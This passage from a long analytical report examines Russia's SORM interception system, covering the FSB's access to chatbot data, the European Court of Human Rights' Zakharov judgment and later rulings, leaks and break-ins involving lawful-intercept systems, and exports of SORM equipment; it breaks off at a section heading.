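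An organisation learns more from a demand than it would under SORM, because its staff see which database the FSB wants, can ask a lawyer about it and can keep the letter. But the passage that Meduza quotes from the law does not require a judge's approval or limit the demand to named suspects. A copy of a clinic's appointment database gives the FSB records on every patient, whereas a warrant for one patient's calls would cover only that patient. Once the FSB has the copy, the clinic cannot see whose records officers look up.

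If a database contains private messages, the constitutional requirement for a court order should still apply. How the FSB handles such databases in practice is not publicly known.

### Where Alisa and GigaChat stand

Russia's two best-known chatbots are Alisa (also spelled Alice), from Yandex, and GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. The AI law that took effect on 1 September 2026 does not appear to put either under SORM. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives GigaChat and YandexGPT, Yandex's language model, as examples of the models the law covers. Its summary of the law's 13 articles includes no duty to give the FSB access to users' data, which is consistent with the government's decision in the spring to drop that requirement.

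Russia's AI law affects where conversations are kept. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, explain that a developer who wants state support for a "sovereign" or "national" model must generate and store the model's answers in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. From March 2027 the government will be able to reserve certain uses for these models. Data stored in Russia remains subject to other laws that give the FSB a right to read it, although storage there does not itself create that right.

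One such law is the Information Act. Its definition of an organiser seems to cover chatbots, since they receive and process prompts, which are electronic messages from internet users. It would be odd for the definition to cover a bank's support chat but not a chatbot with millions of users. But the draft AI law of March 2026 would have expressly applied the organisers' rules to large AI services. The drafters may have thought that the existing definition did not cover these services, or they may only have wanted to prevent arguments. Roskomnadzor's register should settle this, but it is not established whether either chatbot is on it.

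Yandex's fine over Alisa is the closest thing to a test case. Meduza's *Always listening* (2025) describes the service at issue as Alisa's smart home system (the speakers and the devices connected to them) rather than the chatbot on its own. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* (2025), the same judge had already fined Yandex 10,000 rubles each time it refused access to data on other services.

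Sources told the business daily Vedomosti that people had thought the law applied mainly to messengers, and that the FSB could now in effect demand data from almost any IT service. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one fine by a district judge. But the company was fined for withholding data from a voice assistant, and there is no obvious reason why typed questions should have more protection than spoken ones.

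The case also shows that the FSB did not have the access it wanted at the time. T-invariant's statement that law enforcement has access to Yandex's and Sber's servers is therefore too broad, at least for Alisa in mid-2025.

Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025) notes that Sber's chatbot, GigaChat, is integrated into Max, the national messaging platform, which may make it easier for the services to reach. Messengers are the clearest example of an organiser, so the services can probably obtain a question typed to GigaChat inside Max in the same way as a message to a friend. This would not automatically apply to the same question typed on GigaChat's own website.

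Both companies are also likely to fall under the rules for network owners, which cover large technology companies and banks that hold their own addresses. If so, they must keep three years of records showing when, from where and on what device a user logged in. It is less clear whether the "user actions" they must store include the text of prompts. No known Russian ruling decides whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as private communication, which officers would need a judge's permission to read. A prompt travels over a telecommunications network, as a message to a friend does, but the user is not corresponding with another person.

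The power to demand copies of databases makes some of these uncertainties less important. In 2025 Yandex could deny the FSB access to Alisa's data by paying fines of 10,000 rubles each. If Yandex is still refusing to connect Alisa to SORM, Alisa's databases do not qualify for the exemption, and the FSB has been able to demand copies of them since April 2026.

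## Which checks disappear when the provider is shut out?

The most thorough outside assessment of SORM is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in Roman Zakharov v. Russia, issued on 4 December 2015. A Grand Chamber of seventeen judges found unanimously that Russia's interception rules violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The judges examined whether each safeguard in the rules would work.

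An officer can misuse a system like SORM by listening without a warrant, lying to a judge to get one, or continuing to listen after it expires. He can also record someone lawfully and then sell the recording. No single check would catch all of these abuses, so it matters which checks a country gives up when it shuts the provider out.

### How Zakharov sued without proof

Zakharov ran a publishing company, edited an aviation magazine and chaired the St Petersburg branch of the Glasnost Defence Foundation, which gives journalists legal support. In December 2003 he sued three mobile operators, asking the court to make them remove the equipment they had installed for the FSB. A district court dismissed his claim two years later, and the city court upheld the ruling in April 2006. The courts said that he had not proved anyone had intercepted his calls, and that the presence of the equipment alone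 did not interfere with his privacy.

He applied to the European court that October. The Russian government objected that he was not a victim. The court does not normally review laws in the abstract, so an applicant has to show that a law directly affected him. But because people cannot complain of a wiretap they do not know about, the court in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978) let them challenge a surveillance law without showing that anyone had used it against them. Later decisions were less consistent, and some required a "reasonable likelihood" that the services held information about the applicant. Woods (2015), in *Zakharov v Russia, Grand Chamber re-affirms case law on state surveillance*, notes that challenges to surveillance laws had had mixed results.

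The Zakharov judgment adopted a two-part test for whether someone can challenge a surveillance law. The court asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because he belongs to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses the service, and whether the country offers an effective remedy to people who suspect surveillance. The applicant has to show that his own situation puts him at risk only if such a remedy exists. Russian law covered every mobile phone user and offered no effective remedy, so Zakharov could sue as an ordinary subscriber.

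Dmitry Dedov, the Russian judge, voted with the others but disliked this approach. He pointed out that the court had earlier approved the German and British systems based on their laws, and that both countries had since had major surveillance scandals. He would have preferred to rule on actual interceptions, and he thought that victims find out sooner or later. The scandals show that good rules on paper can fail. But some victims never find out, so a court that waited for proof of interception would hear the fewest cases from countries that disclose little about their surveillance.

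### What a judge would catch

A judge who decides whether to allow listening before it starts is the main protection against a weak or invented case. For example, the officer investigating the St Petersburg burglaries might want to listen to a man who is unconnected to them but competes with the officer's cousin in business. A judge who asks for evidence linking the man to the burglaries may well discover that there is none.

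The European court accepted that Russia's requirement of a court order was an important safeguard, but found that judges were given too little information and were not required to check enough. The agency can withhold material about informers and methods, which may leave a judge unable to tell whether the suspicion has any factual basis. Neither of the two statutes requires the judge to check for reasonable suspicion or consider whether a less intrusive method would be enough. The Constitutional Court had said that judges should examine the grounds for each request, but it said so in "decisions", and the law expressly obliged lower courts to follow only its "judgments". Some of the grounds are also too vague to test a request against. For example, no Russian law defines a threat to "ecological security".

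Zakharov produced notes in which three district courts, in the Tambov and Tula regions and in Dagestan, summarised their practice from 2010 to 2013. One wrote that it never refused an agency's request for a warrant. Another wrote that agencies never attached supporting material, and none of the courts had ever asked an agency for more. All three considered it enough for a request to refer to information of a kind listed in the statute. Two had issued warrants that named no person or telephone number and covered every call in the area of a crime. The government defended such warrants as an exceptional way to identify who had been at the scene.

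He also submitted national figures from Russia's Supreme Court:

| Year | Requests approved in criminal cases | Requests approved under the 1995 statute |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 130,083 (97.9%) | 245,645 (99.8%) |
| 2010 | 136,953 (97.6%) | 276,682 (97.4%) |
| 2011 | 140,047 (96.7%) | 326,105 (99.0%) |
| 2012 | 156,751 (95.9%) | 372,744 (99.0%) |
| 2013 | 178,149 (93.9%) | 416,045 (99.0%) |

These approval rates prove less than they seem to, because an agency that drops its weak requests before they reach a judge would also succeed nearly every time. In criminal cases, the share of refusals also tripled, from 2 to 6 per cent. Total approvals rose by 58 per cent in four years, so Zakharov's claim that they had almost doubled was an exaggeration.

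The notes are better evidence because the courts describe in them how they decide, though they cover only three courts in a very large country. The European Court of Human Rights concluded from the notes and figures together that Russian judges did not check for reasonable suspicion in everyday practice. That conclusion is most convincing for the 1995 statute, which accounted for 70 per cent of approvals in 2013 and does not require a prosecutor to approve the request first.

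Even an excellent judge can review only the requests that agencies send him, so he cannot refuse an interception that an officer never requests. In urgent cases, he decides only whether the agency may continue intercepting beyond 48 hours. He cannot rule that there was no emergency or order the agency to destroy what it has already recorded.

### What showing the warrant would catch

The court described the requirement to show a warrant to the provider as "one of the important safeguards against abuse". This requirement stops an officer who has no warrant, or whose warrant has expired or names a different number. A phone company employee can notice any of these problems without knowing anything about the burglaries.

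One of the two retrospective orders that Zakharov found covered Mr E.'s calls for exactly six months, the normal legal maximum, so it looks regular apart from its starting date. If officers began listening on that date, they had no warrant to show anyone for the first fourteen weeks, and an operator that insisted on seeing one would have made them wait.

The court found that a system like Russia's, in which officers need not show a warrant to the provider "or to anyone else", was "particularly prone to abuse". It did not hold that direct access is unlawful in itself, and it accepted that no system can completely rule out a dishonest official. But because Russian officers had the technical means to bypass the judge, the other safeguards had to be especially strong. The court then examined whether anyone would notice if officers bypassed the judge.

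### What logs and a supervisor would catch

A log cannot stop an officer from eavesdropping for personal reasons, but it would let an inspector find out afterwards. The court concluded that the ban on logging in Order no. 70 made it impossible for a supervisor to discover interceptions made without a warrant. That is slightly too strong, since agencies may keep their own registers, but an officer who intercepts without a judge's approval is unlikely to record it there.

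In Russia, prosecutors are mainly responsible for inspecting interceptions, and the court doubted their independence. The Prosecutor General appoints them after consulting the regional executive, and the same office approves investigators' requests for interception and supervises how officers carry it out. Prosecutors cannot examine the security services' tactics, methods and means, and they may inspect the FSB's counter-intelligence interceptions only if an individual complains. If they find a breach, they can act to stop it, but no specific rule requires anyone to destroy the unlawful recordings.

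The government did not produce any inspection reports or prosecutors' orders to remedy a breach. The court also took into account that the Prosecutor General's Office had been unable to get the attachments to Order no. 70 from the ministry, which suggested that its inspection powers were weak.

The judge who issued the warrant cannot replace the provider's checks, because nobody tells him what the interception produced and he has no power to check whether officers kept to the warrant's terms. The law also gives the President, parliament and government a supervisory role, but no published rules explain how they should perform it.

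A good supervisor would catch some abuses that a phone operator could not. If an officer records a businessman under a valid warrant and sells the transcript to a rival, the operator has no way of knowing, because the agency keeps the recording on its own premises. An inspector with access to those premises could find out who had opened the file and ask why. Russia would therefore need independent supervision even if it began showing warrants to operators.

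### What notice, a remedy and statistics would catch

The person under surveillance often knows things that an inspector does not. If the police told the cousin's competitor a year later that they had listened to his calls in a burglary case, he would know he had no connection with any burglary, and he might guess who was behind the surveillance.

The court did not require notice in every case, because an investigation can last for decades and notifying a suspect may expose an agent or a method. But it held that the authorities should tell the person as soon as they can without defeating the purpose of the surveillance. In Germany, an independent commission decided when that was possible.

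Russian law does not require the authorities to tell people, at any stage, that their communications were intercepted. A person may learn of an interception if prosecutors use the recordings against him or if somebody leaks them. He can then ask for information about the data, but only if he already knows the facts of the surveillance and has not been proved guilty of an offence. Even then he has no right to see the documents. The agency may give him only "information" that contains no state secrets, and the law makes the collected data a state secret.

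Russia listed four kinds of court proceedings open to people with a complaint. The European Court of Human Rights found that each was useful only to someone who already knew about the interception. The government supplied several judgments to show that the proceedings worked, but nearly all concerned searches and seizures, which people know about when they happen. Only one concerned the interception of calls, and that claimant had learned of it from the criminal case against her.

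A special tribunal can make up for a lack of notice. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a system that never notified people, because anyone who suspected interception could complain to a tribunal without first proving that it had happened. The tribunal could then investigate what the complainant could not find out.

Public statistics can show that something is wrong overall, though they cannot identify a particular unlawful interception. Prosecutors' reports on their inspections are confidential and do not separate interceptions from other secret operations. The Supreme Court's figures cover requests that judges approved, not interceptions that officers carried out. If the equipment kept even an anonymous count of interceptions, anyone could compare it with the number of approved requests. Judges approved about 594,000 requests in 2013,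 so a count of, say, 900,000 interceptions that year would have needed explaining, although some of the difference might be innocent because one order can cover several people.

### How the gaps combine

If the officer enters the competitor's number at the remote terminal, no judge learns of it and the operator cannot see it. The equipment keeps no log for a prosecutor to compare with the court orders. If the FSB carries out the interception as counter-intelligence, a prosecutor can inspect it only after somebody complains. The competitor will not complain, because nobody has told him about it. If he becomes suspicious and sues, the court will ask him to prove the interception, as it asked Zakharov.

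Most of these rules have some justification when taken separately, but together they mean that an unlawful interception comes to light mainly by accident.

They also make it hard to say how common abuse is. Besides the two retrospective orders, Zakharov produced transcripts of politicians' private conversations that had appeared online. He also produced press reports about high-ranking police officers suspected of intercepting the calls of politicians and businessmen in return for bribes from their rivals. Witnesses in that case reportedly said anyone could buy a transcript of another person's calls from the police.

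The court held that this material indicated arbitrary and abusive practices that appeared to result from inadequate safeguards. Dedov doubted that a few examples, none of them about Zakharov himself, proved that the whole system needed changing. The examples are weak evidence of how often officers broke the law. But better evidence would have had to come from logs, inspection reports or notices to the people under surveillance, and Russian law provided none that an outsider could use.

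### The Russian government's defence

The government argued that a court had to authorise every interception, apart from the first 48 hours in urgent cases, and that the agency had to justify its request, though it withheld material about informers to protect them and their families. In June 2013 the Supreme Court had told lower courts to check that any restriction of rights was proportionate. The President, parliament and prosecutors all supervised the agencies. The government also cited an earlier Slovak case, *Orange Slovensko*, in which it said the European court had accepted that private companies could install interception equipment and even pay for it. Zakharov was not suspected of any crime, and the government said nobody had ever listened to his calls.

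Its best evidence was a handful of cases in which Russian courts had enforced the rules, so the warrant requirement evidently had some force. In 2009 the Supreme Court found that officers had acted unlawfully by putting a camera in someone's office and tapping the telephone there without a warrant. In 2013 it refused to admit recordings that officers had made under the urgent procedure, because no judge had ruled on whether they were lawful. A court had also convicted a customs official of intercepting another person's calls.

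In all these cases, the surveillance had already come to light. Officers who need evidence for a trial have a good reason to get a warrant, since the court will otherwise exclude the recording, but that reason doesn't apply to an officer who wants to learn a politician's plans or sell a conversation. Zakharov's lawyers argued that officers therefore needed a warrant only when they meant to use the material in court, and the government gave no example that rebutted this. Its account of presidential supervision was not reassuring either, because the department responsible consisted of officials from the Interior Ministry and the FSB.

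### How much is a provider's check worth?

There are good reasons not to rely on phone companies as a check. An employee who receives an order signed by a judge does not see the evidence, so they cannot tell whether the suspicion is reasonable. The company needs a state licence, so it has little reason to challenge an order. Every extra person who sees a target's name could also warn the target.

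A provider can do little about bad judges, because a warrant from a corrupt or careless judge looks the same to a phone company as any other. *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in January 2022, describes how the president of the Sofia City Court, which was then issuing more surveillance warrants than any other court in the country, lost her post over the way she had organised this work. She was later found guilty of deliberately authorising surveillance in breach of the law. In 2021 Bulgaria's parliament began investigating possibly unlawful surveillance of opposition politicians, journalists and hundreds of protesters, all under warrants from a different court.

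The Bulgarian government argued in that case that providers were an additional safeguard because they could refuse access to stored metadata if the legal conditions were not met. The court did not address this argument, and found a violation because of weaknesses in the judges' review, the supervision, the notice and the remedies. A provider's check cannot make up for the absence of these safeguards.

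But a provider can be useful without judging the evidence. If officers must hand over a court order to get the data, an officer who has none must forge one. Forgery is a further crime, and it leaves a document with the name of a judge, whom anyone can ask whether he signed it. The provider's copy of the order is also a record that the agency does not control. If the agency's file goes missing or its date is changed, an inspector can check the provider's copy.

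These checks require neither courage nor legal expertise. A clerk can do most of what is needed by checking the number, the dates and the name of the court, then filing the order. Russian courts approved about 1,600 requests a day in 2013, which is an ordinary amount of office work when divided among all the country's operators.

Direct access does not remove the risk of leaks. The officers suspected of taking bribes for other people's conversations worked in the police's own technical department. Shutting out the provider means fewer people know the targets' names, but those who remain can listen without anyone else noticing. European Union governments, which also have secrets to keep, decided in a 1995 resolution that operators should send intercepted communications only to the agency named in the authorisation. An operator can hardly do this without knowing what the authorisation says.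 The European court contrasted the Russian system with this resolution.

A court office or an independent commission could serve as the outside check instead of a phone company, holding the controls and releasing each interception after seeing the warrant, without the operator learning anything. The essential safeguard is that someone outside the agency must act before the data moves and leave a record. The provider is usually the easiest choice because it already has the data. An AI company that received an order for one user's conversations could make the same simple checks as a phone company. Where a company has a duty to report and sends the material itself, the missing check may instead be a judge's review.

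### Later rulings on direct access

The European court has become stricter about supervision since 2015, but none of its main later rulings bans direct access outright. Strasbourg Observers (2022), a blog about the court's work, noted that *Ekimdzhiev* had attracted much less discussion than *Zakharov*. Even so, *Ekimdzhiev* is more useful for anyone designing a supervisor.

By 2022 Bulgaria had a National Bureau to inspect surveillance, which was far more oversight than Russia had. The court still found that the Bureau was not independent enough. Members could come from the security services and return to their old jobs when their term ended. One of the agencies that the Bureau inspected also vetted its members, and could force a member out by withdrawing his security clearance. The Bureau could not order anyone to destroy unlawful recordings. It notified people only when it found that they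 had been surveilled unlawfully, so people whose surveillance it considered lawful had no chance to dispute that finding.

*Ekimdzhiev* also requires safeguards similar to those for secret surveillance when a state makes companies store everyone's metadata and then looks up individuals in it. The court relied on *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a Grand Chamber case on bulk interception, which accepted that collecting metadata in bulk can be as intrusive as collecting content. That judgment allows states to intercept communications in bulk, but their law must clearly define the grounds, the circumstances and the procedure for authorising it.

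The later case closest to SORM is the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Pietrzak et Bychawska-Siniarska et autres c. Pologne* (2024). Polish law made providers store metadata for twelve months, including records of calls, locations and website visits. The police could take it without involving a provider's staff if a confidential agreement between the police and the provider allowed this. The court found that the authorities therefore had permanent, unlimited and direct access, and that providers did not know when the authorities used it.

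Poland is a member of the European Union, so this kind of access is not limited to Russia or to countries that bought Russian equipment. The Polish version was narrower because it covered metadata and the company had to sign an agreement first. Once it had signed, though, the company knew no more about individual searches than a Russian operator does. The court considered direct access when describing how serious the interference was, but it found a violation mainly because the law made companies store everybody's metadata indiscriminately. Courts could review the authorities' access afterwards, but the judges held that this was not enough to prevent a violation.

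The court found two further violations. One concerned ordinary police surveillance, which needed a judge's approval. *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens' privacy rights*, an article from the digital rights network EDRi, puts the approval rate for wiretaps as high as 99 per cent, much the same as in Russia. UODO, the Polish data protection authority, has objected that judges give no reasons when they approve these requests. The other violation concerned an anti-terrorism law that let the head of the Internal Security Agency put foreigners under surveillance for three months without asking a judge. His supervisors were a minister and the chief prosecutor, who was also the minister of justice.

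The court's ruling in the Telegram case, *Podchasov*, came three months before *Pietrzak* and applied the reasoning of *Zakharov* to messaging services. The later cases leave a state free to argue that direct access is acceptable if the other safeguards are good enough. No state has yet won that argument in these cases, and it would be hard to win, because the supervisor would have to detect searches that nobody outside the agency had seen.

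### What became of the judgment in Russia

The European Court of Human Rights awarded Zakharov 40,000 euros for his costs and nothing for the violation itself. One judge, Ineta Ziemele, dissented on that point because she thought the 9,000 euros he had requested for the violation was very reasonable. The judgment also obliged Russia to change its law. The court normally lets the state choose how to do this, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe.

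Bulgaria shows what this supervision can achieve when a state takes part. After losing an earlier case in 2007, it rewrote much of its surveillance law, created the National Bureau to inspect surveillance, and gave people a right to claim damages. When the court ruled against Bulgaria again in 2022, it found the law significantly improved but still inadequate. By October of that year the government had submitted an *Action Plan* (2022) to the Council of Europe to fix the remaining faults.

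After the European court's judgment, Russia moved in the opposite direction. The Yarovaya laws gave the security services more stored data to search the following year, and the 2018 Tele-Mag ruling let them keep remote access to operators' databases. Even the security logs that the ministry ordered in November 2026 do not meet the court's objection, because they will go to the services themselves.

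The European Court of Human Rights (2026) had 6,642 applications against Russia pending on 1 July 2026, but it can consider only events from before Russia left the convention in 2022. Someone in Russia who suspects the FSB is reading his messages now has to rely on the domestic remedies that the court found ineffective in 2015.

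## What has gone wrong where access was built into networks?

Building access for the authorities into a network creates a security risk, because someone else could use it. A burglar who steals the police's key to a block of flats can open every door, however honest the police are. A country adds an exclusion risk when it keeps the provider away from the equipment, because the provider's staff can then neither notice misuse nor stop it.

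SORM carries both risks. The law in Greece and the United States did not shut phone companies out of interception, so the break-ins there are mainly evidence about the security risk.

### Misuse by people entitled to listen

Russian officers can legally listen to politicians. On 12 November 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the authorities had lawfully tapped Maxim Petlin, a regional opposition leader in Yekaterinburg. According to Privacy International's *In ex-Soviet states, Russian spy tech still watches you*, Petlin had taken part in rallies where people spoke against giving the security services more powers, and the court treated this as a demand for "extremist actions". The problem was what Russian judges would count as a threat, and excluding the provider made no difference to Petlin. An operator that checked the paperwork would have had no reason to object, since the highest court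 in the country accepted it.

*Russian Cyberpunk*, a book by the investigative journalist Andrey Zakharov (not the Roman Zakharov of the Strasbourg case), describes a recording used against Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. According to the summary in Aris (2025), *Russia's Big Brother SORM mass surveillance system*, officers recorded a key conversation after the court order had expired, and Navalny's lawyers failed to get the recording excluded. Aris doesn't mention how late the recording was, so it may have been an oversight. But a clerk at the phone company with a copy of the order could have seen the end date and stopped the interception.

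The case also weakens the Russian government's best argument in Strasbourg, that its courts enforce the warrant rules once a breach is discovered. Here the defence knew about the breach, and the court still admitted the evidence.

Judges seem to have become even less of an obstacle since then. Aris reports that Russian courts approved nearly seven million surveillance requests from 2016 to 2024, an average of almost 780,000 a year. The Moscow Times (2013) put the 2007 figure at 265,937. In 2023 judges rejected 272 requests and approved more than 500,000, a refusal rate of about one in 1,800, compared with about one in 100 under the 1995 statute in 2013. (Aris prints the 2023 rate as 0.00005 per cent, but it is about 0.05 per cent.) Former FSB officers told Zakharov that a judge usually spent five to fifteen minutes on a request.

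In his book, Zakharov also writes that an unnamed contact told him higher-ranking officers can log in to any account on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, without a password and see what its owner sees. If so, encryption between the user's phone and the company's servers doesn't protect messages from these officers, who read them after the company has decrypted them. One anonymous contact is weak evidence, but in 2012 an FSB official made a similar remark to the journalists whose investigation Privacy International published: "We can use SORM to take stuff off their servers behind their backs." Both remarks are also consistent with social networks' legal duty to give the security services access.

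Some intercepted calls are made public. On 19 December 2011, five days before a large opposition rally, the website lifenews.ru posted nine recorded phone calls of Boris Nemtsov, a former deputy prime minister. Nemtsov blamed the FSB and said the authorities wanted to divide the protesters. No operator could have confirmed or refuted the FSB's involvement.

Officials also sell data. Zakharov said in Veridica's *The Surveillance State* that Russian police officers are poorly paid and have wide access to databases, so someone will always sell. The data for sale included that of FSB agents, and a broker known as "Redadmin" helped the journalist Christo Grozev track down the ones who poisoned Navalny, according to Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2025). The market deals in many kinds of state records, so it is weak evidence of how often officers sell SORM recordings.

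### Leaks from the equipment and the companies that make it

In April 2018 an acquaintance told the programmer Leonid Evdokimov about a device on the network of Rostelecom, one of Russia's largest operators. The device was showing traffic statistics to anyone who visited its address. Evdokimov scanned the Russian internet for similar devices and found 30 more, at no fewer than 20 providers. Meduza's *Suspicious sniffers* (2019) reports that they held what looked like customers' phone numbers, logins, email addresses and GPS coordinates.

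One device in Moscow held more than 300,000 sets of coordinates. After Evdokimov removed duplicates and rounded the coordinates, about 10,000 remained, and 9,000 of those were in Sarov, a closed town where Russia designs nuclear weapons. He also found the subject lines of emails that contractors for the nuclear centre had apparently sent, and a foreign spy could have read all of this without breaking into anything.

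An employee at one provider told Evdokimov that the device was a standard box from MFI Soft, a large maker of SORM equipment. MFI Soft denied this and blamed corporate security systems run by the telecoms companies' customers. Evdokimov accepts that his evidence is not conclusive, because only two of the 30 addresses carried software with MFI Soft's name. But the data looks like ordinary people's, because it arrived as steadily on holidays as on working days.

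The same employee explained why nobody had checked the box. The manufacturer asks for remote access to maintain the equipment. Some operators restrict who can connect, while others trust the manufacturer and assume that anything involving the FSB must be secure. Operators could have protected their customers by restricting access, without learning whom the FSB was watching. But a company has little reason to examine a machine that it did not want, is not allowed to use and must keep its staff away from. Providers began closing the pages in June 2018, after Evdokimov contacted them, but six devices were still open when he presented his findings in August 2019. They were closed a day later, after a Telegram channel published his talk. The ministry's November 2026 order addresses this fault by banning the connection of SORM systems to the open internet.

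People who build the equipment can see traffic as well. Meduza's *He helped build the surveillance system the FSB uses* (2026) tells the story of Ivan Kirsanov, a programmer at MFI Soft from 2023 to 2024. He left Russia in 2025 with an archive of SORM documents, which he gave to the investigative outlet iStories. By his own account, one job had him record live traffic from Tele2, a mobile operator, in Nizhny Novgorod, and he needed no special clearance to watch what real people were doing. He said every developer at the company could have done the same.

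Kirsanov is challenging France's refusal to give him asylum, so he has a reason to stress how much he knows, but his admission also reflects badly on him. If it is true, it is the clearest example of the exclusion risk among these cases. The 1995 statute lets a judge authorise an officer to investigate a crime, and has no procedure for a programmer who needs realistic data to test his code. Tele2 would have had no way to distinguish his activity from the FSB's.

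There were limits to what he could read. Nasha Niva's *How the system used by the FSB to monitor Russians online works* summarises the archive. SORM receives a full copy of an operator's traffic and stores what it can extract in "Yanvar" (January) for six months to three years. It can access ordinary phone calls and text messages, but it does not decrypt modern websites. When someone searches on Google, SORM records the visit to google.com but not the question or the answer. Similarly, it should not be able to read a prompt typed into an encrypted chatbot website. The FSB would have to get the prompt from the chatbot company, which helps to explain why it pressed Yandex for access to Alisa.

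Another leak in 2019 exposed plans for the system, but not anyone's messages. An employee of the Finnish manufacturer Nokia, which maintained the network of the Russian operator MTS, plugged a drive of old work documents into his home computer, and a configuration mistake let anyone on the internet open it. Chris Vickery of the security firm UpGuard found the drive, and Nokia secured it within four days of his report. According to TechRadar's *Data leak reveals how Russia uses telecoms for surveillance*, the files included floor plans with the positions of SORM devices in telephone exchanges. Involving MTS in each interception would not have prevented this leak, because equipment in every exchange needs plans, and many people in several companies will hold copies of them.

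### Break-ins where phone companies were not shut out

The best-known break-in of this kind happened in Athens in 2004 and 2005, when eavesdroppers listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Two computer scientists, Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's exchanges, made by Ericsson, contained software for lawful wiretaps, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program that would have let its staff order wiretaps and see which ones were running. The intruders planted their own software in the exchanges and switched on the wiretap functions directly. The exchanges then sent copies of the tapped calls to prepaid phones the intruders controlled.

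In January 2005 the eavesdroppers updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and in March Ericsson found the planted program. Vodafone removed it within days, which probably warned the eavesdroppers and made them harder to trace.

The Vodafone case is strong evidence of the security risk, because the intruders used functions that the manufacturer had installed for the police. No law kept Vodafone's engineers away from their own exchanges, so they could have the fault investigated. Without the companion program, however, Vodafone had equipment that could intercept calls but no list of active wiretaps. In practice, it knew as little as a Russian operator does about whose calls its equipment was copying. A provider's right to inspect its equipment is much less useful if the equipment doesn't show which calls are being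 intercepted.

The American case is larger and less clear. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese hacking group, broke into at least nine large telecommunications companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The group's targets included the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

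None of this shows that the wiretap systems caused the breach, though they gave the intruders more to steal once they were inside. Hackers who control enough of a carrier's network can steal call records without using those systems. A former official told Gallagher that the group used SS7, an old protocol phone networks use to exchange signals, for some early reconnaissance. That official and a second one said the hackers did not get in that way.

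T-Mobile did much better than the other carriers. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and his colleagues spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity. When they found a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, four of them went there and cut its cable. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), early detection spared the company a widespread breach. A Russian engineer who suspected intruders in a SORM device could not disconnect it without risking a fine for his company.

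However, the other carriers were just as free to inspect their networks, and the hackers still got in. Letting a provider inspect its network removes the risk that comes from shutting it out only if the provider has staff who carry out the inspections.

The Russian design may even be better at keeping the names of surveillance targets from hackers. American carriers know whom they are intercepting, so a hacker inside a carrier may find the names. Russian operators don't have them, so a hacker would have to get into the SORM equipment or the FSB's terminal. This protects the secrecy of investigations, but not the millions of subscribers whose traffic the equipment can reach.

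In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States, despite federal restrictions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Internet traffic passes through many companies' networks, so appearing on a route does not prove that a company took part. Chen (2026) reports in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* that Chinese experts rejected the investigation's findings as politically motivated and without factual basis.

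### SORM equipment abroad

A country that buys SORM equipment from Russia takes on both risks, and the seller may also keep a way in. Two reports have tried to establish who the buyers are. *Commonwealth of Surveillance States*, Bourgelais's report for the digital rights group Access Now, draws on company websites, earlier investigations and a few confidential informants, with sources up to December 2012. Recorded Future took a list of Russian manufacturers and searched press releases, local news and interception laws for their customers. It found at least eight exporters and at least fifteen telecoms companies that were likely customers.

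| Country | Named by | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Recorded Future | Presidential order introduced SORM in 2010; the national operator installed it in 2012 |
| Kazakhstan | Both | The Russian manufacturer Protei lists the operator Astel as a customer |
| Kyrgyzstan | Recorded Future | Draft rules of 2012 almost identical to Russia's; three operators on Protei's list |
| Uzbekistan | Both | MFI Soft equipment reached the state operator through an intermediary, ALOE Systems |
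| Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | Bourgelais | Local services use copies of SORM |
| Cuba | Recorded Future | Protei lists the operator ETECSA as a customer |
| Nicaragua | Recorded Future | Purchases from Russian SORM suppliers and a similar interception law |

Protei's customer list is weaker evidence than the laws and installation announcements, because the company also sells ordinary telecoms products. Ukraine used a version of SORM too. An engineer who ran a SORM testing laboratory in St Petersburg told Privacy International that Ukrainian officers could interrupt a conversation, which went beyond what Russia's system allowed.

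Russian suppliers benefited from familiarity and price. The security services of the former Soviet republics grew out of the KGB and already had similar laws. In Kyrgyzstan, a parliamentary committee calculated that the Russian device for connecting the equipment to the control post would cost a third as much as one from the Israeli firm Verint. Western companies also took part in the surveillance. Bourgelais reports that subsidiaries and joint ventures of the Nordic operator TeliaSonera cooperated with the security services of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan in intercepting the calls of journalists and opposition figures.

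Recorded Future thinks Moscow can probably get into systems that Russian companies supply, given those companies' ties to the Russian services and the value of the data. This inference is reasonable, but no case on record proves it. The nearest is a Kyrgyz scandal in which politicians' phone conversations appeared online around 2010. Radio Liberty's Kyrgyz service later reported that Russian-made interception equipment could have recorded them, and two Russian manufacturers were accused of leaving backdoors in it, which both denied. Bourgelais adds that Central Asian services struggled to find staff to run the equipment, and suspects that someone else may be operating it. The shortage could equally mean that much of it stood idle.

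### Why the known cases are a poor sample

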